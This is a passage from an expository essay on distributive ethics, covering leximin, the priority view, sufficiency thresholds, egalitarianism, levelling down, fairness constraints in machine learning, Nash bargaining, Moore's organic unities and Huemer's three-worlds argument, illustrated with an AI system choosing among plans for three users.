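Maximin, the most extreme member of the family, ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. It ranks plan C first, because nobody falls below 5. But it rates plan A no better than doing nothing, since Ana is at 1 either way, even though Chloe gains sixteen units and nobody loses any. *Leximin* corrects this by breaking ties. If the worst-off people are equally well off in two outcomes, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on, so it ranks plan A above doing nothing.

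Leximin satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle and separability but not continuity, and it can require huge sacrifices for tiny gains. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone in a group has the same serious chronic illness, and one member, Darsh, also gets occasional tension headaches. A pill could either keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Under leximin, Darsh gets the pill, even if there are thousands of others.

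Defenders of the priority view can reply that their view doesn't imply this. Parfit says that the priority isn't absolute, and that large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. With a finite ε, curing enough people does outweigh Darsh's headaches. But the reply is weaker when ε is above 1, because the size of one person's benefit then counts only up to a limit. Suppose that Ana falls from 1 to 0.9. At ε = 1, a rise for Chloe from 9 to 10 makes up for it exactly. At ε = 2, where a person's score is −1/x, Ana's score falls by 1/9, and no gain to Chloe could raise hers by that much. Two people at Chloe's level could outweigh the loss if both rose to 20. A designer who finds this limit unacceptable has a reason to keep ε at 1 or below.

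Rawls's difference principle is a different rule from maximin, although people often call maximin "Rawlsian". The difference principle applies to a society's basic institutions, such as its property and tax systems, and not to each decision made within them. It measures how people fare by primary goods, such as income, rather than by welfare, and it considers the long-term prospects of the least advantaged group rather than those of whoever happens to be worst off. It also applies only after a society has secured equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls's arguments concern the institutions that citizens could accept living under, so they don't by themselves support using maximin in an AI system to weigh its users' welfare.

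### Why the absolute level should matter

An egalitarian can say that Ana's gains are more urgent because it is unfair for her to have less than Chloe. Someone who holds Parfit's view can't give that explanation. If nobody wrongs Ana by having more than she does, and an extra unit benefits her no more than it benefits Chloe, it is hard to see why Ana's unit should count for more morally.

Adler answers that each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them. Suppose a transfer takes some welfare from Iris, who is better off, and gives the same amount to Juan. Iris has a claim against the transfer, and Juan has a claim to it. The size of the benefit can't decide between them because the amounts are equal. But if a person's level of welfare affects the strength of their claim at all, Juan's claim is stronger. The argument doesn't rely on any complaint about inequality, and other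 people's levels of welfare don't matter.

A utilitarian will deny that a person's level of welfare affects how much a benefit to them counts. On a rival principle that the encyclopedia calls Difference Comparison, when two people's interests conflict and nobody else's are at stake, the person with more to gain should win. Any ranking that satisfies this principle and the basic assumptions about welfare and impartiality must be the sum view. So each side can derive its formula from a simple judgement about two people, and neither judgement proves the other wrong. Arneson, in *Prioritarianism*, considers utilitarianism defective because it has no special concern for people who are very badly off. Nagel's case supports him to some extent, because the sick child's need seems urgent even if we ignore his sibling. The priority view faces a harder problem when only one person is involved and the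 outcome is uncertain, because it can then recommend something other than what is best for that person in expectation.

### Zero points and units

A second objection, which John Broome has pressed, is that the priority view is only the sum view with different labels. If we rename the square root of welfare "welfare", adding up square roots becomes utilitarianism. The encyclopedia's reply is that the two scales give benefits different relative sizes. A rise from 4 to 9 is a larger benefit than a rise from 1 to 4 on the original scale, but the two are equal on the new one. Someone who measures welfare before considering the moral ranking can't switch scales at will.

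This reply works only if benefits can be measured independently. Sen thought he had a way to do this, but Greaves doubted it. Gambles would also provide an independent scale, but by Harsanyi's theorem, the priority view would then have to violate unanimity about gambles.

Even with a good measure of benefits, the ε family needs a true zero. Suppose we had set the zero too high and everyone is really 100 units better off than the table shows. The plans would stay in the same order by total, but the square roots would now add up to 31.43 for A and 31.41 for B, putting A back in first place. Far from zero the curve is almost straight, so the priority for people who are worse off nearly disappears. At zero the problem is the opposite. For any ε of 1 or more, a single person at zero makes the score minus infinity, whatever happens to everyone else. If anyone's welfare is negative, the formula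 doesn't work at all.

Changing the unit multiplies everyone's welfare by the same number, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged at every ε. The formula needs a true zero but no particular unit, so it requires what the philosopher Nebel calls an interpersonal ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Nebel considers this the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare. Some other concave curves, such as −e^(−x), don't need a true zero, but with these the choice of unit can change the ranking.

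Unlike the rest of the family, Nash welfare doesn't require different people's welfare to be measured in the same unit. When we compared totals, multiplying only Ana's levels by twelve moved plan C from last place to first. With Nash welfare, the same change multiplies all four products by twelve, so their order doesn't change. A designer who can locate each person's zero but doubts that one user's unit matches another's could therefore choose ε = 1 without any view about how much priority the worse off deserve.

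### Giving people enough

The philosopher Roger Crisp argued that priority for the worse off should stop at some point, a proposal Temkin (2003) sets out in *Egalitarianism Defended*. Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people until their lives are sufficiently good. People below that threshold have absolute priority over those above it, except where only trivial benefits are at stake. Among people below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, but nobody above it has priority.

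Crisp illustrates this with a choice about who gets fine wine in Beverly Hills. The wine can either raise 10 rich people from a welfare level of 80 to 82 or raise 10,000 super-rich people from 90 to 92. He finds it somewhat absurd to favour the rich over the super-rich, and concludes that priority disappears entirely at such levels.

The first judgement is consistent with the priority view. With square roots, the 10,000 outweigh the 10 by roughly a thousand to one, and the 10 would come first only if ε were above about 59. The second judgement matters more, and we can test it by comparing one rich person with one super-rich person. Here the square roots give the rich person's gain about 6% more weight, a difference too small for most people to detect intuitively. Temkin adds that the labels are misleading. We picture one film star on $1 million and another on $20 million and assume that they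 are equally well off, but the example stipulates that they are not.

Nils Holtug gives a case that doesn't involve wine or money. In it, welfare depends only on how long people live, and 100 years is enough. Half the population lives for 100 years and the other half for 300. Sharing out a life-extending drug so that everyone lives for 200 years looks like an improvement. On Crisp's view, however, the two outcomes are equally good, because everyone already has enough and the total stays the same.

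A small change in the threshold can also change which plan the rule selects. With a threshold of 4, plans B and C both bring Ana, Ben and Chloe up to that level, so the rule selects B for its higher total. With a threshold of 4.1, Ana falls 0.1 units short under B, so the rule selects C, which has ten fewer units of total welfare. If that shortfall counts as trivial, Crisp's exception would restore B, but someone would then have to decide how small a shortfall must be to qualify.

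## Equality as a relation between people

If an AI system does nothing, Ana is at 1 and Chloe is at 9. Plan A leaves Ana at 1 and raises Chloe to 25. Ana is no worse off, but she is now 24 units behind Chloe instead of 8. On the priority view, Chloe's gain counts for less than the same gain to Ana would, but it still counts in favour of the plan, and nothing counts against it. On the equality view, the wider gap is a reason against the plan, even if Chloe's gain outweighs it.

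Parfit calls this view telic egalitarianism and defines it by the principle that it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. A utilitarian can also object to inequality because of its effects. It can cause conflict, damage the self-respect of people at the bottom and put some people in the power of others. To leave these effects out, Parfit imagines that nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and the two halves of humanity are unaware of each other. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 145. Anyone who objects to the gap in this case must think that inequality is bad in itself. But someone could also prefer 145 for everyone because of the priority view. At ε = 1, for instance, any equal level above about 141 is better than the split.

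A clearer test keeps two people's lives fixed and changes everyone else's. Temkin imagines that his daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have wonderful lives, but Andrea's is slightly better in every way. Andrea finds a $20 bill on her walk every week, and Becky never does. If Temkin saw the bill first, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He then adds millions of other people, who are either all worse off than the sisters or all better off. On the priority view, Becky finding the money matters equally in both cases, because she is equally well off in both. Temkin thinks it matters more if the others are better off than she is.

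### Comparative fairness

Temkin values equality as the part of fairness that concerns how people fare compared with others. He therefore objects to inequality only when people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. If parents freely make sacrifices so that their children can live better than they did, the gap between them isn't unfair. In another of his examples, John is miserable either because he knowingly made a bad choice and deserved the result, or because a branch fell on him during a walk. Temkin would feel compassion for John in both cases, but only the accident makes John's position unfair. If helping John used up resources that would otherwise go to a worthy charity, Temkin might help him only in the accident case.

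Hausman, in *Is Equality (or Priority) Intrinsically Valuable?*, doubts that fairness explains much about why inequality is bad. If "comparatively unfair" just means unequal, it explains nothing. If it means that people don't get what they deserve, then the match between welfare and desert, not equality, is valuable in itself.

Moss (2009), in *Egalitarianism and the Value of Equality*, suggests an answer to this dilemma. When people have equal claims to something, giving them the same amount is part of treating them fairly. Equality is then a component of fairness, not just a means to it or another name for it. This answer works well when something gives people equal claims, such as having produced a good together. It is harder to see what would give the two halves of Parfit's divided world equal claims.

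Hausman also gives a case that counts against the example of Temkin's daughters. Anne and Abby live in different countries and know nothing of each other. Both have very good lives, but Anne has a three-room apartment, while Abby has four rooms and a larger inheritance. Only one polio vaccination is available, and it would benefit either of them equally. Hausman sees little reason to give it to Anne instead of tossing a coin. Temkin's example may be persuasive partly because a father is choosing between his daughters, and most people expect a father to be even-handed, whatever they think about inequality between strangers.

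### Total welfare and the Gini coefficient

One simple formula for the equality view multiplies total welfare by one minus the Gini coefficient:

value of an outcome = total welfare × (1 − Gini)

To calculate the Gini coefficient, we add up the gaps between every pair of people, then divide by the number of people times their total welfare. Under plan B the welfare levels are 4, 16 and 9, so the gaps are 12, 5 and 7, which add up to 24. Dividing by 3 × 29 gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.28, and the plan scores 21.

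| | Total | Gini | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14 | 0.38 | 8.7 |
| Plan A | 30 | 0.53 | 14 |
| Plan B | 29 | 0.28 | 21 |
| Plan C | 19 | 0.14 | 16.3 |
| Plan D | 20 | 0.27 | 14.7 |

Plan A has the highest total but ranks last of the four, although it still ranks above doing nothing. With three people, the score equals the total minus two thirds of the gap between the best off and the worst off.

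This formula violates separability. Suppose an AI system can raise Ana's welfare from 4 to 5, but only by lowering Ben's from 10 to 8. If Chloe is at 20, the score falls from 23.3 to 23. If she is at 6, it rises from 16 to 17. The change doesn't affect Chloe's welfare in either case, but it leaves Ben further behind her when she is at 20 and brings him closer to her when she is at 6. Someone who holds the priority view will see this dependence on Chloe's welfare as a defect. Temkin wouldn't, since his judgement about Becky depends on how well off millions of strangers are. But it does have a practical drawback, because the system needs information about people its action doesn't affect.

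The formula also settles questions on which egalitarians disagree. Temkin (2001) argues in *Inequality* that at least twelve different considerations can lie behind judgements about how bad an inequality is. Suppose that each of 1,000 people is at either 20 or 80. If only 100 are at 20, this may seem the worst case, because a small minority is worse off than everyone else and the others could put things right while each giving up little. If 900 are at 20, far more people have a complaint, which may be one reason why Temkin's audiences so often name medieval Europe as one of the most unequal periods in history. If the two groups are the same size, the population is furthest from being equal. The Gini formula fits the last of these judgements, since it deducts 15,000 from the total when 500 people are at 20 but only 5,400 when 100 or 900 are.

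Helping people can increase inequality. If an AI system raises the welfare of 400 of the 900 people from 20 to 80, the deduction for inequality nearly triples, but total welfare rises by 24,000, so the outcome still scores higher. Temkin finds it somewhat dismaying that aid to some of the world's poor might make inequality worse, but he doesn't think this is a reason to oppose the aid.

He also thinks that a gap of 1,000 is worse between people at 1,000 and 2,000 than between people at 1,000,000 and 1,001,000, because someone at 1,000 is only half as well off as someone at 2,000. The formula deducts 500 in both cases. The formula also does not distinguish between four people at 2, 4, 4 and 6 and four at 3, 3, 3 and 7, because the two groups have the same total and the same Gini coefficient. Hausman, who gives this example, has no clear intuition about which is better and is wary of people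 who say they do.

A formula that uses only welfare levels also omits Temkin's restriction to undeserved inequality. It deducts the same amount whether a gap resulted from someone's own choice or from a falling branch. To apply his view, an AI system would also need information about how each gap came about.

### Levelling down

If inequality is bad in itself, getting rid of it is always good in one respect, even if this harms the better off and helps no one. Parfit gives the examples of a natural disaster that makes the better off as badly off as everyone else, and of someone who blinds the sighted without helping the blind. The levelling-down objection is that these changes are not good in any respect. It applies even to egalitarians who also value welfare and so don't have to recommend such changes.

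For two people, we can write the equality view as

value of an outcome = total − c × gap

where c measures how bad inequality is. If one person is at 9 and the other at 1, the value is 10 − 8c. If both are at 1, it is 2. Levelling down from (9, 1) to (1, 1) is therefore an improvement overall only if c is greater than 1. When c is between 0 and 1, the change is better in one respect but worse overall.

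Parfit calls people who would sometimes accept levelling down *strong* egalitarians, and those who never would *moderates*. He denies that moderates care only trivially about equality. They might think it better for half of a population to be at 100 and half at 200 than for everyone to be at 100, but worse for half to be at 70 and half at 200, even though this also has a higher total than everyone being at 100. If one person represents each half, these two judgements require c to be between about 0.54 and 1. The Gini formula for two people has a c of 0.5, just below this range. The formula never favours levelling down, but it comes close in a large population, where an extra unit for the best-off person out of a million adds only a millionth of a unit to the score.

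Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world where only some people are. He doesn't conclude that anyone should blind the sighted, since equality isn't all that matters. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he attributes much of the objection's force to an assumption he calls the Slogan, which is that one situation can't be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect.

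He argues that the Slogan has unacceptable implications elsewhere. Suppose the most evil murderers have a better afterlife than the saints, while the saints do as well as they would have done anyway. Most people think this is bad in some respect, but it isn't worse for anyone. Or suppose a generation uses up natural resources and has children straight away, instead of conserving the resources and having different children later. The children born into the poorer world can't complain that the policy made them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed.

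*Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the assumption, arguing that we can understand freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue, but not equality of outcome, in terms of how they affect people. And even if the Slogan is false, it doesn't follow that inequality is bad. Someone might think it bad for murderers to prosper and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. Temkin replies that anyone who accepts one value of this kind needs a reason to exclude fairness. His most persuasive example is a world in which a few people stumble on berries that make them immortal. The berries harm nobody, but if a child learns that she will die and her friend won't, she seems right to say that it isn't fair.

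Hausman thinks the levelling-down objection persuades only people who already doubt that distribution matters in itself, because others will count it against the priority view that it implies there is nothing good in levelling down. That seems too dismissive, since Parfit took the equality view seriously and still thought the objection had great force, though he didn't consider it decisive.

One way to avoid the objection is to make the value of equality conditional. As Moss explains, the philosopher Andrew Mason suggested that equality is valuable only if it benefits at least some people. Moving from (9, 1) to (1, 1) would then be no improvement in any respect. But moving to (1, 1.01) meets the condition, because the second person gains a hundredth of a unit, and it closes nearly the whole gap. If c is greater than 1, this tiny benefit is enough to justify destroying eight units, so Mason's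 condition still needs a limit on how much equality counts. The condition also rules out giving each outcome a fixed score, since the equality of (1, 1) would count in its favour against some alternatives but not others.

Parfit describes another option, *deontic* egalitarianism, on which inequality can be an injustice that someone commits but isn't a bad state of affairs. On this view, the worse off may have a claim to be raised to the level of the others without having a claim that the others be brought down to theirs. A drawback is that the view gives no reason to object to the gap in Parfit's divided world, where nobody has done anything wrong.

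### Fairness constraints in machine learning

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argued that many methods for making algorithms fair were levelling down in practice. These methods typically make some measure of performance equal across demographic groups while preserving as much overall accuracy as possible. In cancer screening, the measure might be recall, the share of people who will develop cancer that the system correctly flags. Suppose recall is 90% for one group and 70% for another. The methods require only that the two figures match, so 90%, 80% or 70% for both groups would be acceptable. If recall becomes 80% for both, the system misses ten more of every hundred people in the first group who will develop cancer.

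Sometimes such a loss makes a gain possible. If a clinic can screen only a limited number of people, flagging fewer in one group may free places for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that do nothing to help the disadvantaged group. They argue that these losses occur because researchers measure fairness only by the gaps between groups, so their corrections can target only those gaps. They cite earlier work on image classifiers. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* had already shown in 2019 that a stricter fairness constraint can leave both groups worse off.

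They proposed *minimum rate constraints* instead, such as requiring recall of at least 85% for every group. The first group could then stay at 90% while the second rose to 85%. This is closer to Crisp's idea of giving people enough than to equality, since a gap of any size can remain above the minimum. Rosenfeld and Xu made much the same criticism in 2025, arguing that a fairness constraint can't express how much benefit there is overall. Their argument is about what constraints can do and doesn't add evidence of how often constraints level down.

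Temkin thinks egalitarians should compare individuals rather than groups, so his view gives these constraints less support than one might expect. Lower recall for an advantaged group also harms its worst-off members, who may be worse off than many people in the other group.

### Equal benefits

A developer might prefer to aim for every user to gain the same amount, rather than compare how well people's lives go. This has some appeal because it doesn't require knowing anyone's level of welfare and makes favouritism easier to rule out. Parfit notes that when someone hands out publicly owned goods that are easy to divide, unequal shares may reasonably make people suspicious. Users who can't see how an AI system weighs their interests have similar grounds for suspicion.

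Whether benefits are equal depends on the baseline. Compared with doing nothing, plan D gives Ana, Ben and Chloe two units each. But if another organisation would otherwise have carried out plan C, plan D leaves Ana two units worse off, Ben one unit better off and Chloe two units better off. The outcome is the same, but compared with plan C it harms Ana, who ends up the worst off of the three.

Equal benefits also preserve existing gaps and can prevent large gains to the worst off. Suppose plan E gives Ana ten units, Ben three and Chloe two, which brings them to 11, 7 and 11. Compared with plan D, Ana and Ben are better off, Chloe is no worse off, and the gap between the best off and the worst off is four units instead of eight. A developer who insisted on equal benefits would still have to choose D. This is levelling down applied to gains, and the equality view doesn't even support it, because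 people's levels are more equal under E.

### Bargaining over gains

Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies people's gains, also selects plan D from the original four. But unlike a rule of equal benefits, it ranks plan E above D, because E scores 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 and D scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

Maximising Nash's product leads to equal gains only when each unit of welfare one person gives up provides another with exactly one unit. Suppose an AI tutor has twelve hours to divide between Ben, who gains one unit per hour, and Chloe, who gains three. The tutor would maximise the total by giving Chloe all twelve hours, for 36 units. It would equalise their gains by giving Ben nine hours and Chloe three, for nine units each. It would maximise Nash's product by giving each of them six hours, for six units to Ben and eighteen to Chloe.

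Like Nash welfare, this rule doesn't need a common unit, and because it uses only gains, it doesn't need anyone's true zero either. This helps a developer who has only clicks and ratings. But the rule ignores how badly off people are to begin with, and it effectively gives each person a veto. A plan that raised Ana and Ben to 20 and left Chloe at 9 would score zero and rank below a plan that raised all three by a tenth of a unit.

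This makes more sense for a deal that people are free to refuse than for public services or emergency aid. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe pool their data to train a model, which they then sell. None could have done this alone, and they contributed equally. The obvious baseline is what each had before the project, because they are dividing something that didn't exist until they worked together. Parfit describes deontic views on which contributors should get equal shares of what they produce together if nobody has a special claim to more. Moss's account supports the same conclusion, since equal claims call for equal amounts.

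The case for equal shares is weaker if the starting points are unjust. If Chloe were ahead because she had cheated Ana, an equal split would let Chloe keep that gain. As Parfit points out, a rule based on cooperation also covers only what people produce together and only those who help to produce it, so it can exclude children, disabled people and future generations. If Ana were too ill to contribute any data, she would have no claim to a share under this rule, even though she is the worst off of the three.

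## The value of a distribution as a whole

If Ana is at 1 and Chloe is at 9, Ana's one unit is good for Ana and Chloe's nine are good for Chloe. On the equality view, the gap of eight makes the outcome worse, although the gap isn't part of either life. Many egalitarians would say that the badness lies in the distribution as a whole. This answer relies on a general idea about value that the philosopher G. E. Moore set out at the start of the twentieth century, with beauty and punishment in mind.

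### Moore's principle of organic unities

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that we shouldn't assume a whole is worth the same as the sum of its parts. His example is being aware of something beautiful. A beautiful object that nobody ever sees has little or no value, and awareness of dull things is often worth next to nothing. Yet Moore thought that being aware of a beautiful object was worth a great deal, far more than the value of the object plus the value of the awareness. He called a whole like this organic.

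The principle also covers bad things. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, Moore suggests that a crime and its punishment, both bad, can together be less bad than the crime alone. He distinguishes between value "as a whole", which comes only from the combination, and value "on the whole", which also includes the value of the parts. Suppose the crime is worth −10, the punishment −4, and the combination +6 as a whole. The punished crime is then worth −8 on the whole, which is still bad but better than −10.

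Critics can often explain such examples without the principle. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood, 2013) discusses the claim that a life that keeps getting better is worth more than one that keeps getting worse, even if the days in each add up to the same value. A sceptic can reply that an upward path usually has good effects, so we may be picturing lives whose days don't add up to the same value. Parfit had the same worry about inequality, so he stipulated that the two halves of his divided world were unaware of each other.

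An apparent organic whole can also be an ordinary sum of badly described parts. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, considers the idea that reading poetry and enjoying it is worth more than the reading and the enjoyment separately. The extra value doesn't appear if the reader's enjoyment comes from a chocolate instead. The relevant part is therefore pleasure in the poetry, an attitude that fits its object. If we count that as a good, adding up the parts may give the right answer.

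### Added value or changed parts

In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguishes two readings of the principle, holistic and conditional. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's, each part keeps its value and the whole has some further value of its own. Moore insisted that something worthless by itself is still worthless inside a valuable whole, just as neither of two stones is itself two. On the conditional reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts change in value when they enter the whole, and the value of the whole is the sum of their new values.

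We can apply both readings to Ana at 1 and Chloe at 9. On the holistic reading, the two lives are worth 1 and 9, and the distribution as a whole has a negative value. If that value is −0.5 for each unit of the gap between them, the outcome is worth 10 − 4 = 6. On the conditional reading, each of Ana's units might count for 1.5 because she is worse off, and each of Chloe's for 0.5. The outcome is then worth (1.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 9), which is also 6.

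The agreement isn't a coincidence. If L is the welfare of the worse-off person, H that of the better-off person and c the badness of each unit of the gap, then

(L + H) − c(H − L) = (1 + c)L + (1 − c)H

Every deduction for inequality between two people therefore corresponds to a pair of weights. When c is 1, the better-off person's units count for nothing, and the formula ranks outcomes as maximin does. When c is above 1, they count negatively, so levelling down can raise an outcome's score. The Gini formula can also be written with weights. For three people, these are 5/3, 1 and 1/3 from the worst off to the best off, and plan B again scores 21. Hurka argues that the two readings can always give the same overall value for an outcome.

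These weights depend on a person's rank, unlike those of the priority view. If Chloe stays at 9 and the other person is at 20 instead of 1, Chloe's nine units count for 13.5 instead of 4.5. On the priority view, her contribution would be the same in both cases because her own welfare is the same.

Even if the readings never disagree about which outcome is better, they still disagree about what it means for something to be valuable in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore believed that such value could depend only on what a thing is like apart from its relations to anything else. He therefore tested a thing's value by imagining a universe that contained nothing else. On the conditional reading this test is unreliable, because it would give Chloe's life a value of 9, when her life contributes only 4.5 alongside Ana's.

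Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, defines atomism about value as the view that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and that a part has the same value in every whole. Brown considers atomism absurd. Moore rejects the first claim and the philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects the second, so both are holists in Brown's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* instead classes Moore as an atomist, because he kept the value of each part fixed. Brown sides with Moore, partly because Dancy's view seems to break a link between what is valuable and what we have reason to do. But Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, appeals to a link between values and reasons to support his own view, so that consideration is unlikely to settle the matter.

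Anyone who accepts the conditional reading must also say which part changes in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Brown the question of whether, when someone enjoys another person's pain, the pleasure is bad because of its object or the pain is worse because someone enjoys it. The same question applies to inequality. We could use the weights of 1.5 and 0.5, leave the value of Ana's life at 1 and reduce Chloe's to 5, or leave Chloe's at 9 and reduce Ana's to −3. All three give a total of 6. Reducing only the value of Chloe's life would suit someone who thinks an unfair advantage is worth less than a fair one. Reducing only the value of Ana's is closer to Temkin's view that inequality gives the worse off a complaint. The holistic reading avoids this choice, but it can't explain to Ana what the inequality has to do with her.

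### Who is equality good for?

In *Three Ways to Value Equality*, Cupit compares an outcome where Alan and Beth are both at 1 with one where Alan is at 1 and Beth is at 2. The first is more equal, but it seems no better in any respect for Alan or for Beth. Cupit asks how equality can be valuable if it is valuable for nobody, and whether it would be fanatical to sacrifice someone's interests for it.

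On the holistic reading, the value of an even distribution belongs to the distribution as a whole and not to any person in it. Moore would have readily accepted this, since he thought that a beautiful world with no minds in it was better than an ugly one. Temkin accepts it too when he rejects the Slogan, which holds that one situation can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. But this kind of good is strange to anyone who believes that ethics is about how things go for people.

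John Broome offered such people another answer in 1991. In a passage that Cupit quotes, he says that inequality is bad because it is unfair, and that this makes it "a bad suffered by individuals". The badness of the gap is then part of how badly things go for Ana. If we include it in her good, we can go back to adding up each person's good.

This looks circular, because we seem to need to know how well off Ana and Chloe are before we can tell how unequal they are. Broome replied that it is only a matter of solving some simultaneous equations. To illustrate, suppose that Ana would be at 1 and Chloe at 9 if we ignored unfairness, and that unfairness costs Ana a third of the distance between her overall good and Chloe's:

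Ana's good = 1 − (Chloe's good − Ana's good) / 3

Chloe suffers no unfairness, so her good is 9. Ana's good must be −3, which is 12 below Chloe's; a third of 12 is 4, and 1 − 4 = −3. The total is 6, the same value as before, but now it is simply the sum of what is good for each person.

An egalitarian who accepts this can answer two earlier objections. The first is the levelling-down objection. Bringing Chloe down to 1 raises Ana's good from −3 to 1, so the change benefits someone in one respect and no longer conflicts with the Slogan. The second comes from Harsanyi's theorem, whose premises imply that the joint coin toss, where Ana and Ben win or lose together, is exactly as good as the split toss. If unfairness harms people, losing is worse for Ana when Ben wins than when he also loses. The joint toss is then better for both of them, provided their prizes are equally good, so someone can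 prefer it without rejecting unanimity for gambles.

The view has its own difficulties. In the example, counting Chloe's life turns Ana's from worth having to worse than nothing. Replacing the third with any fraction below a ninth keeps Ana above zero, but then the gap subtracts less than one unit out of ten. Parfit's divided world is harder still, since half of humanity would be suffering a harm because of people across an ocean that nobody has crossed. Broome's defenders can say that a person doesn't have to know about a harm to suffer it, as when a friend secretly betrays her. But the friend has done something to her, and nobody has done anything to the worse-off half of humanity. Broome's account is more convincing when someone is handing out benefits to people with equal claims to them, as an AI system often does.

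One can also keep a sum without describing inequality as a harm. McNaughton and Rawling (2008), in *Benefits, Holism, and the Aggregation of Value*, hold that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts, provided we value each part in its context. They deny that it is the sum of people's benefits, because then nobody could even question how those benefits are distributed. On their view, Ana's unit could benefit her by 1 and add 1.5 to the value of the outcome.

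Michael Zimmerman's *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* (2015) casts doubt on Moore's principle, and Zimmerman has suggested a related way to avoid it. As Heathwood explains, Zimmerman thinks that "being pleased" is too incomplete a description to have any value, and that only being pleased about something in particular has value. An egalitarian could say the same about "Ana is at 1", which leaves out whether anyone else is at 9. These proposals restore addition, but by putting facts about other people into each part.

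### Huemer's three worlds

In *Non-Egalitarianism*, Huemer (2003) argues that an even distribution of welfare has no value in itself by comparing three possible worlds with only two people in each. Huemer's *Against Equality* gives a simpler version in which the two people, Antoinette and Bubba, each live for a hundred years.

| | First 50 years (Antoinette, Bubba) | Last 50 years (Antoinette, Bubba) | Average over life |
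|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 | 75, 75 |
| World 2 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| World 3 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |

The total is the same in all three. An egalitarian will say that world 1 is better than world 3, where Bubba is worse off than Antoinette for his entire life. Huemer tries to prove that they are equally good, using three premises:

1. It makes no difference to the value of a life how evenly its welfare is spread over time.
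2. Two stretches of history that are exactly alike, except perhaps for when they occur and who is in which position, are equally good.
3. The value of two successive periods together is the value of the first plus the value of the second.

By the first premise, world 2 is as good as world 1 for both Antoinette and Bubba. Each of these worlds also gives the two of them equal lives, so the worlds are equally good. In each half of worlds 2 and 3, one person is at 100 and the other at 50, so by the second premise all four halves have the same value, h. By the third premise, worlds 2 and 3 are then each worth 2h. World 1 is therefore no better than world 3.

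The conclusion follows from the premises, so an egalitarian has to reject one of them. Someone might object to the first step because one person in world 2 is far ahead of the other at every moment, so world 2 isn't equal. Temkin and the philosopher Dennis McKerlie have both argued that inequality at a time can matter even if it evens out over people's lives. Huemer replies that world 2 would then be just as unequal as world 3, which few egalitarians believe. He adds McKerlie's example of two dental appointments, mine at 10:30 and yours at 11:00. If inequality at a time matters, you have a reason to move yours to 10:30 so that we suffer simultaneously, but it is hard to believe that this would improve anything.

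A second way to reject the first premise is to give priority to people during the worse parts of their lives. If we add up the square roots of the four levels in each world, world 1 scores 34.6 and the other two score 34.1. But this view makes steadiness within a life valuable for its own sake, and Huemer finds it much more natural to see giving up some welfare now for a larger gain later as prudent.

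The readings of Moore's principle bear on the other two premises. On the conditional reading, an egalitarian can deny that the four halves are equally good. Perhaps Bubba's fifty good years in world 2 are worth more because they make up for the fifty before. Huemer asks why the later half should compensate for the earlier half and not the other way round. Someone whose machine will make a lot of noise tomorrow can compensate the neighbours today, and he doesn't owe them a second payment once the noise has started. If the second half of world 2 is worth more than the first, while world 2 as a whole is exactly as good as world 1, then one unequal period is worth more than fifty years of perfect equality. To Huemer, this sounds like two wrongs making a right.

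An egalitarian could say instead that both halves are worth more because each makes up for the other. Huemer objects that what people do later would then change the value of something already past. But later events can affect how we describe an earlier one without interfering with the past. For example, the opening goal of a football match turns out to be the winning goal if nobody else scores. Still, an egalitarian who adopts the holistic reading can avoid the issue by accepting that all four halves are equally good and rejecting the third premise.

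### Does value add up over time?

In *Equality and Value-holism*, Bou-Habib (2007) points out that the third premise is atomism applied to time. Atomism seems right for a bag of coins but wrong for a song, since nobody thinks a song is worth the sum of what its bars would be worth on their own. An egalitarian who believes that a fair history has value as a whole has no reason to accept the premise.

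To show that the premise is also implausible in its own right, Bou-Habib supposes that the first fifty years are over. Antoinette has been at 100 and Bubba at 50, and someone now has to decide who gets the better half of what remains. Most people would give it to Bubba. Yet the two possible second halves are equally good in isolation, so if value simply added up over time, it wouldn't matter who got it. (The priority view could explain this judgement as well, as Bou-Habib acknowledges, but it would still count against the premise.)

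Huemer had expected egalitarians to take this route, and he argues that it leads them into a dilemma. World 4 is world 3 with Bubba at 60 instead of 50 in the second half. If equality has more than a trivial value, world 2 should still be better than world 4, so an egalitarian who chooses at the outset picks world 2. If she chooses at half-time, the remaining levels are 100 and 60 in world 4, and 50 and 100 in world 2. Taken alone, the second half of world 4 is better, so she will switch to world 4, although she has learned nothing new.

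The egalitarian could avoid switching by saying that the consequences of her choice at half-time still include all of world 2. But world 2 includes fifty years that have already passed, and Huemer thinks that the consequences of an action can't lie even partly in the past. If he eats a cookie in 2002, for example, he doesn't bring about the combined fact that Napoleon lost at Waterloo in 1815 and he ate a cookie in 2002. So it seems that the egalitarian must either ignore the past and change her mind half-way, or claim that present actions have consequences in the past.

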